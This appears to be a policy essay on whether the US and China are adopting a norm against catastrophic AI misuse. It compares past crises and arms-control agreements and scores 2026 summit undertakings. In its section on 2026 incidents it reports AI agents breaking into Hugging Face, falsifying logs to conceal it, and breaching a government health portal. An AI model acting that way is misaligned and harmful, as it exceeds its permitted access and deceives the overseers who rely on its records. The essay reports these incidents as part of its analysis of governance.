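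Reputation also restrains governments, but only in proportion to their chance of being found out. The Soviet programme's managers escaped exposure for well over a decade. The convention did set a standard that made Pasechnik's and Alibek's revelations a scandal, and Yeltsin felt obliged to say Russia would meet it. The convention's effect since then is uncertain. The United States still accuses Russia of violating it, Russia accuses the United States, and neither can prove its compliance in a way the other would accept.

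Russia halted inspections under the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, then suspended the treaty in 2023. Both Russia and the United States said afterwards that they would stay within its limits. Neither trusted the other, but each had its own reasons to avoid an expensive build-up and could still watch the other's missile silos from space.

A norm that cannot be fully verified is best suited to acts that governments have little wish to commit anyway. A government would lose little by agreeing not to design contagious pathogens with AI, for example, even if it distrusted its rival. AI-assisted attacks on power grids are a poor fit for such a norm because they are useful and easy to deny. A ban on building more powerful AI would be even more dangerous to accept on trust if a hidden project could give the country that cheated a lasting lead.

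## Using a crisis as an opening

A crisis may make rival states more likely to agree on a norm against catastrophic AI misuse. A government that refuses to give up AI-assisted attacks on power grids, for example, might reconsider after such an attack killed thousands of people in several countries. Distrustful states can also agree without a crisis, although many people who work on AI policy believe they can't and so expect agreement to come this way. In 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries agreed to keep military bases and weapons tests out of Antarctica, though no disaster there had prompted them. But in two cases from the early history of nuclear weapons and nuclear power, a crisis does seem to have made agreement more likely, while in a third it did not.

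### Three nuclear frights

| | Cuban missile crisis | Chernobyl | The atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event** | October 1962 | April 1986 | August 1945 |
| **Texts already prepared** | A draft partial test ban and a proposal for faster communications | Voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance | None |
| **Time to agreement** | Under eight months for the hotline, just over nine for the test ban | Five months | Never |
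| **Agreed** | A direct line between the two capitals, and no tests in the air, in space or under water | Duties to report accidents and arrangements for help | Nothing |
| **Left out** | Underground tests and the weapons themselves | Reactor safety standards and accidents with nuclear weapons | Everything in the Baruch Plan |

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two countries were close to war. Their leaders had no quick way to communicate. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. When he decided to withdraw the missiles, he announced it on Moscow radio so that his answer would arrive in time.

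In April 1962, American diplomats had suggested faster communications between heads of government as a small part of a plan for general disarmament. In June 1963, American and Soviet diplomats agreed to set up the Moscow-Washington hotline, which used teleprinters rather than telephones. The agreement did not limit either side's weapons. The two governments first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

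The test ban is better evidence that the crisis changed something. Moscow had rejected a draft of a partial ban that Britain and the United States presented in August 1962. The following July, the three governments met in Moscow and agreed on a similar text within ten days. It covered the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal because Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year and Moscow would accept no more than three. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The Cuban crisis was also not the only reason for the change of mind. Protests against radioactive fallout had been growing since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

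After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government admitted nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985, but countries were free to ignore them. In the summer of 1986, government experts turned the guidelines into two draft conventions in four weeks, and the Soviet Union signed both in September.

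The notification convention requires a country to warn others of an accident if the fallout may cross its borders and seriously affect them. Each country judges for itself whether a release is that serious. Nuclear powers don't have to report accidents with their weapons, though they said they would. Governments did not agree a convention on reactor safety until 1994.

Nobody had a draft agreement ready when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In March 1946 an American panel led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a UN authority that would own and run the world's uranium mines and the plants that made fissile material, and would inspect other nuclear activities. According to a history excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, this radical idea won support because people had just lived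 through a terrible war and expected any future major war to be atomic, and because the scientists who understood the bomb campaigned for international control. Such support can be fleeting, according to the same history.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones first, and settle the controls later. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had its bombs. The United States, under the Soviet plan, would have had to destroy those bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build them. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's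 plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council and the plan went no further.

The quick agreements built on existing texts, which suggests that preparation matters, but they also required much less than the Baruch Plan. A hotline requires almost no concession from either side, and a duty to report accidents requires little more, whereas Baruch asked the Soviet Union to forgo the most powerful weapon in the world while its rival had it. Three cases are too few to show whether the plan failed because it was late or because it was ambitious, though the order in which each side would have had to make itself vulnerable suggests that an earlier draft would not have saved it.

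### How the studies chose their cases

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, has published a study of "warning shots", events that make an extreme future risk vivid without being catastrophic for the whole world. According to the study, a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions hold:

- an established body has the expertise and standing to bring countries together;
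- it is clear what caused the harm;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the main governments' political interests point the same way;
- workable solutions are already available.

Chernobyl met all five, as did the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer, which scientists reported in May 1985. Governments had signed a framework convention on the ozone layer only two months earlier, and the chemical company DuPont, which had opposed regulation, began to support it as substitutes for the harmful gases became profitable. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which has since eliminated about 98% of the substances it controls.

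The Option Space includes crises that did not lead to agreements. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to no treaty, which the study attributes to the lack of harm abroad. The Ebola outbreak of 2014 produced only calls for better coordination. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was by then far more experienced. Governments still responded with a non-binding action plan, so an established institution is not enough to secure a binding agreement.

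Three Mile Island also shows that a crisis can matter years later, since most of the accident's diplomatic effects came after 1980. American nuclear companies responded by founding an institute to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl it became the model for a worldwide association. The international guidelines of 1984 and 1985 were also partly a response to Three Mile Island.

Wilkinson and colleagues similarly argue in their March 2026 Chatham House paper that an AI crisis could create a "narrow opening" for agreements that are now out of reach, because leaders under pressure decide faster and opponents find it harder to block them. The opening closes when attention moves elsewhere. They chose three cases because the responses varied: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, where they treat the response as a failure.

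Only the financial crisis led to substantial new international rules. It hit all the large economies at once, people understood how it had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already knew how to work together. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its defences afterwards, but Wilkinson and colleagues concede that the attack produced little international governance. They also credit it with helping to clarify that states shouldn't attack hospitals. That claim is weak, since UN experts had already agreed in 2015 on a norm against damaging critical infrastructure. The next group of UN experts on the subject broke up in June 2017, a month after WannaCry, without agreeing on a report.

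Wilkinson and colleagues expect the best results from crises that hurt every major power equally. Equal harm would help, but it can't be essential. Chernobyl did the United States little harm, and the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both superpowers without destroying a city in either.

Neither study draws on a complete list of crises. The Option Space chose well-documented events that people in AI governance often mention, and people are more likely to mention an event that led to something. Suppose that four of 40 crises each led to an agreement, and that a fifth agreement came about without a crisis. A researcher who started from the agreements would find that four out of five had followed a crisis, while one who started from the crises would find that nine out of ten had led to no agreement. Only the second figure helps a diplomat judge what to expect from the next crisis.

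Some crises have led to no agreement. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were coming, and the duty officer judged it a false alarm. Hardly anyone heard about this until the 1990s, so it put no pressure on governments. The NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017 spread from Ukraine around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military, but no agreement followed. NotPetya is probably a closer parallel to an AI-assisted attack than a reactor accident is.

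Deciding what counts as an agreement also takes judgement. The Option Space distinguishes the health regulations that governments revised after the 2003 SARS outbreak from a new binding treaty, although those regulations are also legally binding. "Political alignment" is even harder to assess, because the best evidence that governments' interests aligned is often that they agreed. The Option Space presents its conditions as a rough map and acknowledges that they overlap.

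### The incidents of 2026

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters for these details, adds that Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal.

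Calls for restraint grew louder. OpenAI's chief scientist advocated "voluntary slowdowns" until there were shared safety standards, according to a column in Jewish World Review. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development in their September talks. The intrusions were only one cause. The column links the alarm to AI systems' growing ability to improve themselves, and Anthropic had said in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, that slowing down would probably be good.

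Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, so the July intrusion can't explain why the United States and China set one up in September. Earlier security concerns following Anthropic's release of its Claude Mythos model to only a limited group may have helped. A week before the Beijing summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that these concerns made it time for talks. That same month, Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued for a narrow conversation about extreme risks and misuse, noting that Chinese laboratories had begun to test for them.

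The incident channel, which the two governments agreed at the same time as the dialogue, was more a result of the summer's events. Bessent proposed a notification system to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York the weekend before the September summit, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. The Arabic news site Arab48 reported that Bessent had listed uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups among the risks the two sides discussed. American officials announced the plan before the leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

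The timing and the subject both fit, but the channel might have been created without the incidents. Researchers had already been proposing one, and officials were also worried about biological misuse. Trump does not seem to have been frightened. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he said that he and Xi had spent little time on AI and had mostly discussed his new name for it. The incidents probably gave officials a reason to add a channel to a dialogue that was already coming. Any opening they created was small, since The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders announced no major breakthrough when they met again in Shenzhen in November.

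These incidents also bear only indirectly on a norm against misuse. As far as anyone has shown, nobody ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face or the Australian portal, so a rule against deliberate use would not have covered either case. A run of accidents could even draw attention away from deliberate attacks.

AI accidents show what the same systems could do if misused deliberately. They also make it harder to recognise an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that no attack was under way if its AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A government accused of breaking a norm on misuse could say that its agents had acted on their own, and sometimes that would be true. A record of real accidents, built up through an incident channel, would help others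 judge such claims.

### When a crisis makes agreement harder

The Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline, but it also made the Soviet Union more determined to catch up. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, warned an American negotiator that the United States could never do this to his country again, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly as many long-range missiles as the United States. A government humiliated by an AI-assisted attack could draw the same lesson and spend heavily on offensive AI. A government that had successfully carried out such an attack might see even less reason to give up the method.

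Governments may also spend a crisis arguing about blame. The United States and China never agreed on how COVID-19 began, and the dispute damaged cooperation on the disease. Countries adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025 after more than three years of negotiation, but without the United States and without settling how they would share pathogens. An epidemic suspected of being designed with AI would raise the same question about its origins, and the accusation would be more serious. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* says earlier talks between the two countries on AI turned into "energetic airings of grievances", and Chinese state media suspect that American talk of AI safety is a cover for a blockade.

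Fear of blame encourages secrecy, as it did in Moscow in the first days after Chernobyl. Fallout exposed that accident within two days, but a company whose AI agents had broken into a foreign network could hope that nobody would trace them, and its government might prefer not to know. Rules that punish every disclosed incident would strengthen the temptation to conceal them, so a reporting system needs to treat prompt disclosure more leniently than concealment.

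Haste is also a danger. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the United States should talk to China but accept no enforceable limits, because others would use them to catch up. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. This is a reason to refuse bad limits, but not all limits. The concern is especially strong after a disaster, when a leader who wants to be seen acting may sign an agreement that his own experts haven't examined, so it is also a reason to have them examine possible terms in advance.

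### What to prepare

The wording of an agreement is the easiest thing to prepare before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol's amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. The United States and others had drafted proposals for it years before governments adopted it in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend fixing a text's main duties in advance and leaving the rest in separate modules, so that negotiators can choose those that suit the emergency. The separate bans on AI-made weapons and on attacks on water and power could each form a module, and a duty to help investigators could form a third. After an engineered epidemic, diplomats could agree on pathogens without first settling their differences over power grids.

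The people who would use the text need to know one another. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. Those talks are a mixed precedent, since China has suspended them in a dispute over Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a military hotline cut off in the same dispute reopened in November 2023 but was little used. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A line run by technical staff, who have routine business to discuss, may survive a dispute better than one reserved for ministers. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* also argues for a dedicated channel because the existing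 ones are too slow and lack the necessary expertise.

Officials on both sides would need to agree on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly meet Triolo's test but might well not meet Chan's. A low threshold would make important warnings hard to spot among trivial ones, while a high one would delay a warning until the harm was done. Governments could use both, with technical staff sharing information about break-ins and leaders hearing only about the gravest cases. Triolo adds that each country would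 first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents to the government.

A forum is the hardest thing to prepare. In 1986 the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Western governments trusted its experts, so there was no dispute about where to meet. AI has no equivalent body. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest building up the international network of AI safety institutes and giving it emergency response teams, starting with countries that already share intelligence. Such teams could work quickly among allies, but the network did not include China when it began in 2024, and Chinese officials would have little reason to accept its findings on an attack blamed on China. The new bilateral dialogue does include the right two governments. They could use it now to run a joint exercise on an imaginary outbreak or blackout, and to choose in advance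 a few scientists from other countries whose conclusions both would consider.

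## Testing whether a norm has been adopted

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and each time at least one of their governments reported an understanding on AI. Governments report many understandings that change nothing, so identifying a norm requires tests that an empty promise would probably fail. Those tests also need to be tried on older cases.

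### Six tests

1. Both sides publish matching words. When only one government reports an undertaking, the other can later deny having made it.
2. The words define the forbidden conduct closely enough for an outsider to tell a breach from a permitted act. A promise to be "responsible" doesn't do this, while the ban on lasers designed to blind people does.
3. Domestic orders follow. A president's promise reaches soldiers, spies and companies only through laws, directives and licences. An order that already existed is weaker evidence than one that the promise brought about.
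4. Other governments criticise breaches in the norm's terms, accusing the culprit of breaking an accepted rule and not merely of doing harm. The reply matters too, because a government that pleads an exception, as the United States did over its mines in Korea, admits that there is a rule.
5. Behaviour changes at some cost. A state that stops doing something useful gives better evidence than one that renounces what it never wanted.
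6. The commitment survives a change of leader or a serious quarrel between the parties.

Governments can easily pass some tests of adoption without sincerely accepting the norm. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that two governments have sincerely accepted a norm, and that sincere governments publish matching statements 90% of the time and insincere ones 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, matching statements raise the chance of sincerity to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%.

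A change that requires a government to give something up is better evidence of sincerity than a joint statement. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a government is sincere, and that half of sincere governments make such a change within a year, but only 5% of insincere ones do. Seeing the change raises the chance to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.035), or 81%. Not seeing it lowers the chance only to 18%, because half of the sincere governments wouldn't have acted yet either. These figures are invented, but they show why an observer should put little weight on a joint statement, and why a recent commitment may be sincere even if it has changed nothing yet.

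### The UN cyber norms of 2015

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it serving the public. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on its members to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine.

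The American charges against Russian military intelligence officers cover that attack, a second blackout in Kyiv a year later, and NotPetya. In December 2023 hackers cut off service to about 24 million customers of Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, and Ukraine blamed the same Russian unit. Russia has denied responsibility for such attacks.

The norm's wording leaves large gaps. Each state decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical, and the norm covers causing damage but not preparing to cause it. American agencies found Chinese hackers in energy and water networks, but the hackers had not switched anything off, so it is hard to say that China had broken the norm. The same is true of the malware that the United States reportedly placed in Russia's grid.

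Governments do criticise one another for breaking the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public. After hackers disabled Albania's online government services in July 2022, Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations, and the White House accused Iran of disregarding the norm. Iran denied involvement. A denial is weak evidence that a government recognises a rule, because the government may only want to avoid retaliation. However, no government has openly claimed a right to black out foreign cities in peacetime.

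The norms have also lasted. All UN members endorsed them again in 2021 and agreed in 2025 to set up a permanent forum to discuss them, even though Russia was by then at war with Ukraine and relations between Washington and Beijing had worsened. But there is little sign that the norms have stopped any government from carrying out a useful attack. The infrastructure norm would look like a success if it were judged only by texts and speeches.

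### Obama, Xi and commercial theft

Obama and Xi made a narrower commitment on 25 September 2015, while the US government was threatening sanctions on Chinese companies that profited from hacking. They announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets and other business information to give its own companies an advantage. Both governments published the commitment. It did not cover ordinary spying, so it would not have forbidden the earlier theft of some 21.5 million people's records from the US government's personnel office.

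The United States gave up nothing new, since Obama had already barred American agencies from this kind of theft in January 2014. China published no equivalent order, though The Washington Post reported that it had arrested several hackers at the request of the United States shortly before Xi's visit.

The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from the security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. It counted about 60 active intrusions by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before Obama and Xi's announcement.

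FireEye offered several explanations. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with stealing companies' secrets, and researchers were exposing Chinese hackers in unusual detail. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which probably discouraged officers from hacking for private profit. The threat of sanctions added pressure in 2015. All of this could have reduced theft even if no one in Beijing had come to think it was wrong.

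The hackers may also have become harder to detect, and FireEye could count only what it detected. Around this time, much of the work seems to have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful. Some groups may have switched to targets in other countries. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that Chinese attacks on Russian industries such as defence and aviation had nearly tripled by mid-2016. FireEye's count also does not separate commercial theft from the kinds of spying that the two presidents had not agreed to stop, so even an exact count would not have shown whether China was complying.

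Some hackers carried on. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that groups it linked to the Chinese government tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the day after it. FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups breach companies' networks in the United States, Europe and Japan over the following nine months.

Trump's first administration reaffirmed the agreement with China in October 2017, so it formally survived a change of president. Then the trade war began, and by November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with working for Chinese intelligence in a hacking campaign against companies in at least a dozen countries. Britain said the hacking went against a matching promise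 China made to it in 2015. China called the American accusations fabricated.

The precise wording didn't prevent the relapse, but it let several governments say exactly which promise they thought China had broken. The undertaking probably helped to prolong a decline in the behaviour it covered, though that decline had started for other reasons. An assessment made in mid-2016 would have been too generous, which is a good argument for waiting to see how an AI undertaking holds up in a quarrel before judging it.

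### What Biden and Xi left behind

The US-Chinese record on AI begins with the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, which both countries endorsed at Britain's summit, along with 26 others and the European Union. They warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They resolved to identify risks and develop policies in response, but they didn't forbid anything.

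Biden had signed an order two days earlier that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the United States signed the ministers' statement, which listed helping non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons as an example of a severe risk. China attended but didn't sign. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States refused.

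Biden and Xi made a more definite commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments made this public. It is clearer than anything else the two countries have said about AI because it names a single decision that a machine must not make. It doesn't cover the systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response, although a president with ten minutes to decide might rely on them heavily.

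American policy already contained the principle, and the following month Congress passed a law with a similar statement. China keeps its procedures for nuclear command secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any order followed. Neither government is known to have wanted to let a computer make the decision, so they probably gave up nothing by promising not to. The United States voted against a 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, but probably because it objected to that text and not to the principle.

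### Beijing and Washington, 2026

In May 2026, Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other non-state actors. This is the undertaking closest to a norm against catastrophic misuse, but also the one with the fewest public details. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, described the promise of the summit's new channels as "uncertain".

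One-sided announcements from that summit called for caution. The White House also reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its own, but Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Four months later, China did publish an understanding that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, so a claim that one side makes alone can later become a shared text. The protocol had not become one by September, when neither government mentioned the protocol or non-state actors in the passage on AI that it published after the Washington summit.

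In September, both governments published their agreement on the dialogue and the incident channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them seventh of eight items. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

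The White House set limits on the US-China superintelligence dialogue almost as soon as it was agreed. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

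Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that possible incidents could be either accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks using AI. Only the attacks would breach a norm against misuse, and an alert about an accident might never become public. The channel could therefore work well for years and provide little evidence of whether such a norm had been adopted.

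### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, before that month's meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

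Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also contrasted Trump's position with Xi's call for cooperation on safety.

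The American claims came a day later. Bessent told a television interviewer that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Trump told reporters at the White House that AI "may be too super", and that he and Xi would therefore set up "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. But it found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

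Trump's two positions are compatible. He rejects rules that other countries would help write, but says he will accept some that he and Xi write themselves. The superpowers also began the Non-Proliferation Treaty by writing a text themselves, but they meant from the start to offer it to everyone else, and Trump has given no sign that he intends to do so.

Russia was also in Shenzhen. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on the same day, and its four main commitments concerned UN reform, energy, international courts and nuclear war, according to STL.News' *Trump Reveals China Summit Results and AI Plans* (2026). AI was not among the declaration's main subjects, even though it was issued by the leaders of the three states whose consent matters most.

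### Where the American and Chinese accounts differ

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two September wordings one after the other, and they are almost the same. The November texts diverge.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Whether it exists yet** | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
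| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **The term "super intelligence"** | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| **The leaders' aims in September** | Trump: to leave AI "exactly where it is", which was also "China's position" | Xi: to keep AI's development "always under human control" and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse |
| **Military decisions, November** | No "major military operation" without a human being involved | AI in general should always remain "under human control" |
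| **New rules, November** | "Joint guardrails" | Greater cooperation on AI, with no specific mechanism |

The small differences in wording in September matter little. "Established" and "agree on the establishment" may be a matter of translation, and either gives the two governments until the end of the month. The disagreement over a new term for AI is more revealing. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported, but the ministry kept writing "AI" in its own text. If the White House could treat that polite reply as agreement, it may have done the same with vaguer remarks about weapons.

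Only China's account of the September talks mentions misuse. According to that summary, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. The White House passage on the dialogue refers only to "risks and benefits". Trump claimed that China shared his wish to leave AI alone, while at the White House Xi called for the two countries to manage it, as Khaleej Times reported.

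The gap is wider on military decisions. In a single interview quoted by The Straits Times, Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone picked a target. The third would allow thousands of automatic strikes once a general had ordered the operation, and a person watching a screen could count as being involved.

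None of these versions has a counterpart in the Chinese account. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows Xinhua, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. He had used nearly the same phrase in September. The phrase could cover military decisions, but nobody could cite it against a Chinese general who let software choose his targets. The Chinese foreign ministry's account also records Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes, but describes no agreed mechanism.

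Chinese summaries of summits are usually general, so China's silence doesn't amount to a denial. The White House had not yet issued its own written account when NDTV published its report on the meeting, and the claims about guardrails and human involvement both come from spoken remarks.

### The scores

In the table below, "unknown" means that the public record doesn't settle the question.

| Undertaking | Matching words | Conduct defined | Domestic orders | Breaches criticised in its terms | Costly change | Survival |
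|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN infrastructure norm (2015)** | Yes | Partly | Unknown for Russia and China | Yes | No clear sign | Yes, as a text |
| **Obama-Xi on commercial theft (2015)** | Yes | Yes | US order came first; China's unknown | Yes | Disputed | Survived a new president, not the trade war |
| **Bletchley Declaration (2023)** | Yes | No | US order, since revoked | No act to criticise | No | Weak |
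| **Human control of nuclear use (2024)** | Yes | Mostly | US policy came first; China's unknown | No known breach | Probably none | Unknown |
| **Protocol on non-state actors (May 2026)** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No known case | None known | Too early |
| **Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026)** | Nearly | No: "incident" is undefined | Unknown | No known case | None known | Outlasted one quarrel so far |
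| **Humans in military decisions (November 2026)** | No | Partly: "major" and "involved" are vague | Unknown | No known case | None known | Too early |
| **Joint guardrails (November 2026)** | No | No | None possible yet | No act to criticise | No | Too early |

Some of these scores are debatable. Trump's voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 might help keep dangerous models from terrorists, but nothing public connects it with the protocol Bessent had announced the month before. The dialogue also gets some credit for surviving the quarrel over chips, because both presidents still talked about cooperating on AI even though the Commerce Department had tightened its rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But three days of friction is a much easier test than the trade war of 2018.

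The column on criticism is worth watching. In the interview where he reported the agreement on military decisions, Bessent also complained about cyberattacks that used Chinese models, but he didn't claim that China had broken any understanding on AI. If he thought there was a norm, that was the natural time to invoke it.

### The start of a norm, or talk without cost

On a hopeful reading, the two governments have moved a long way. In 2023 they joined 26 other countries in a general warning. In 2026 they published a text of their own, with a date and a communication channel, even though the American president says he wants to leave AI alone. After the May summit, scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. When Obama and Xi announced the undertaking on commercial theft, it was also only a sentence from a summit. Early in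 a norm's life, its promoters have won some official language and little else, so the AI record is roughly what we would expect if a norm were emerging.

The evidence also fits the possibility that both governments are talking for other reasons. Beijing wants to stop further American export controls and protect a trade truce that the two sides have extended by only two months beyond 10 November. Trump wanted results to announce from his trip. Chinese commentators think Washington asked for the talks because it fears falling behind, according to Asia Times (2026). If Chinese officials agree, they will take American interest in safety as a sign of weakness rather than restraint. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he told a panel that dialogue could still help build confidence.

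Much also depends on Trump and Xi personally. NDTV reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, but Trump has only two years left in office. The last change of president is not encouraging, because Trump's officials started AI talks afresh instead of continuing Biden's. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the Trump administration's first AI dialogue with China, more than two years after the Geneva talks of May 2024.

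For now, the sceptical reading is better on catastrophic misuse. No published undertaking between the two countries forbids anyone to use AI to make a pathogen or attack a water supply, and neither government has visibly given up anything. The statement on nuclear weapons is the nearest to a norm, but it concerns a decision that both governments already wanted to keep for themselves. However, the oldest of the 2026 undertakings dates only from May, and on the illustrative figures above, even a year without a change that required some sacrifice would not rule out sincere acceptance.

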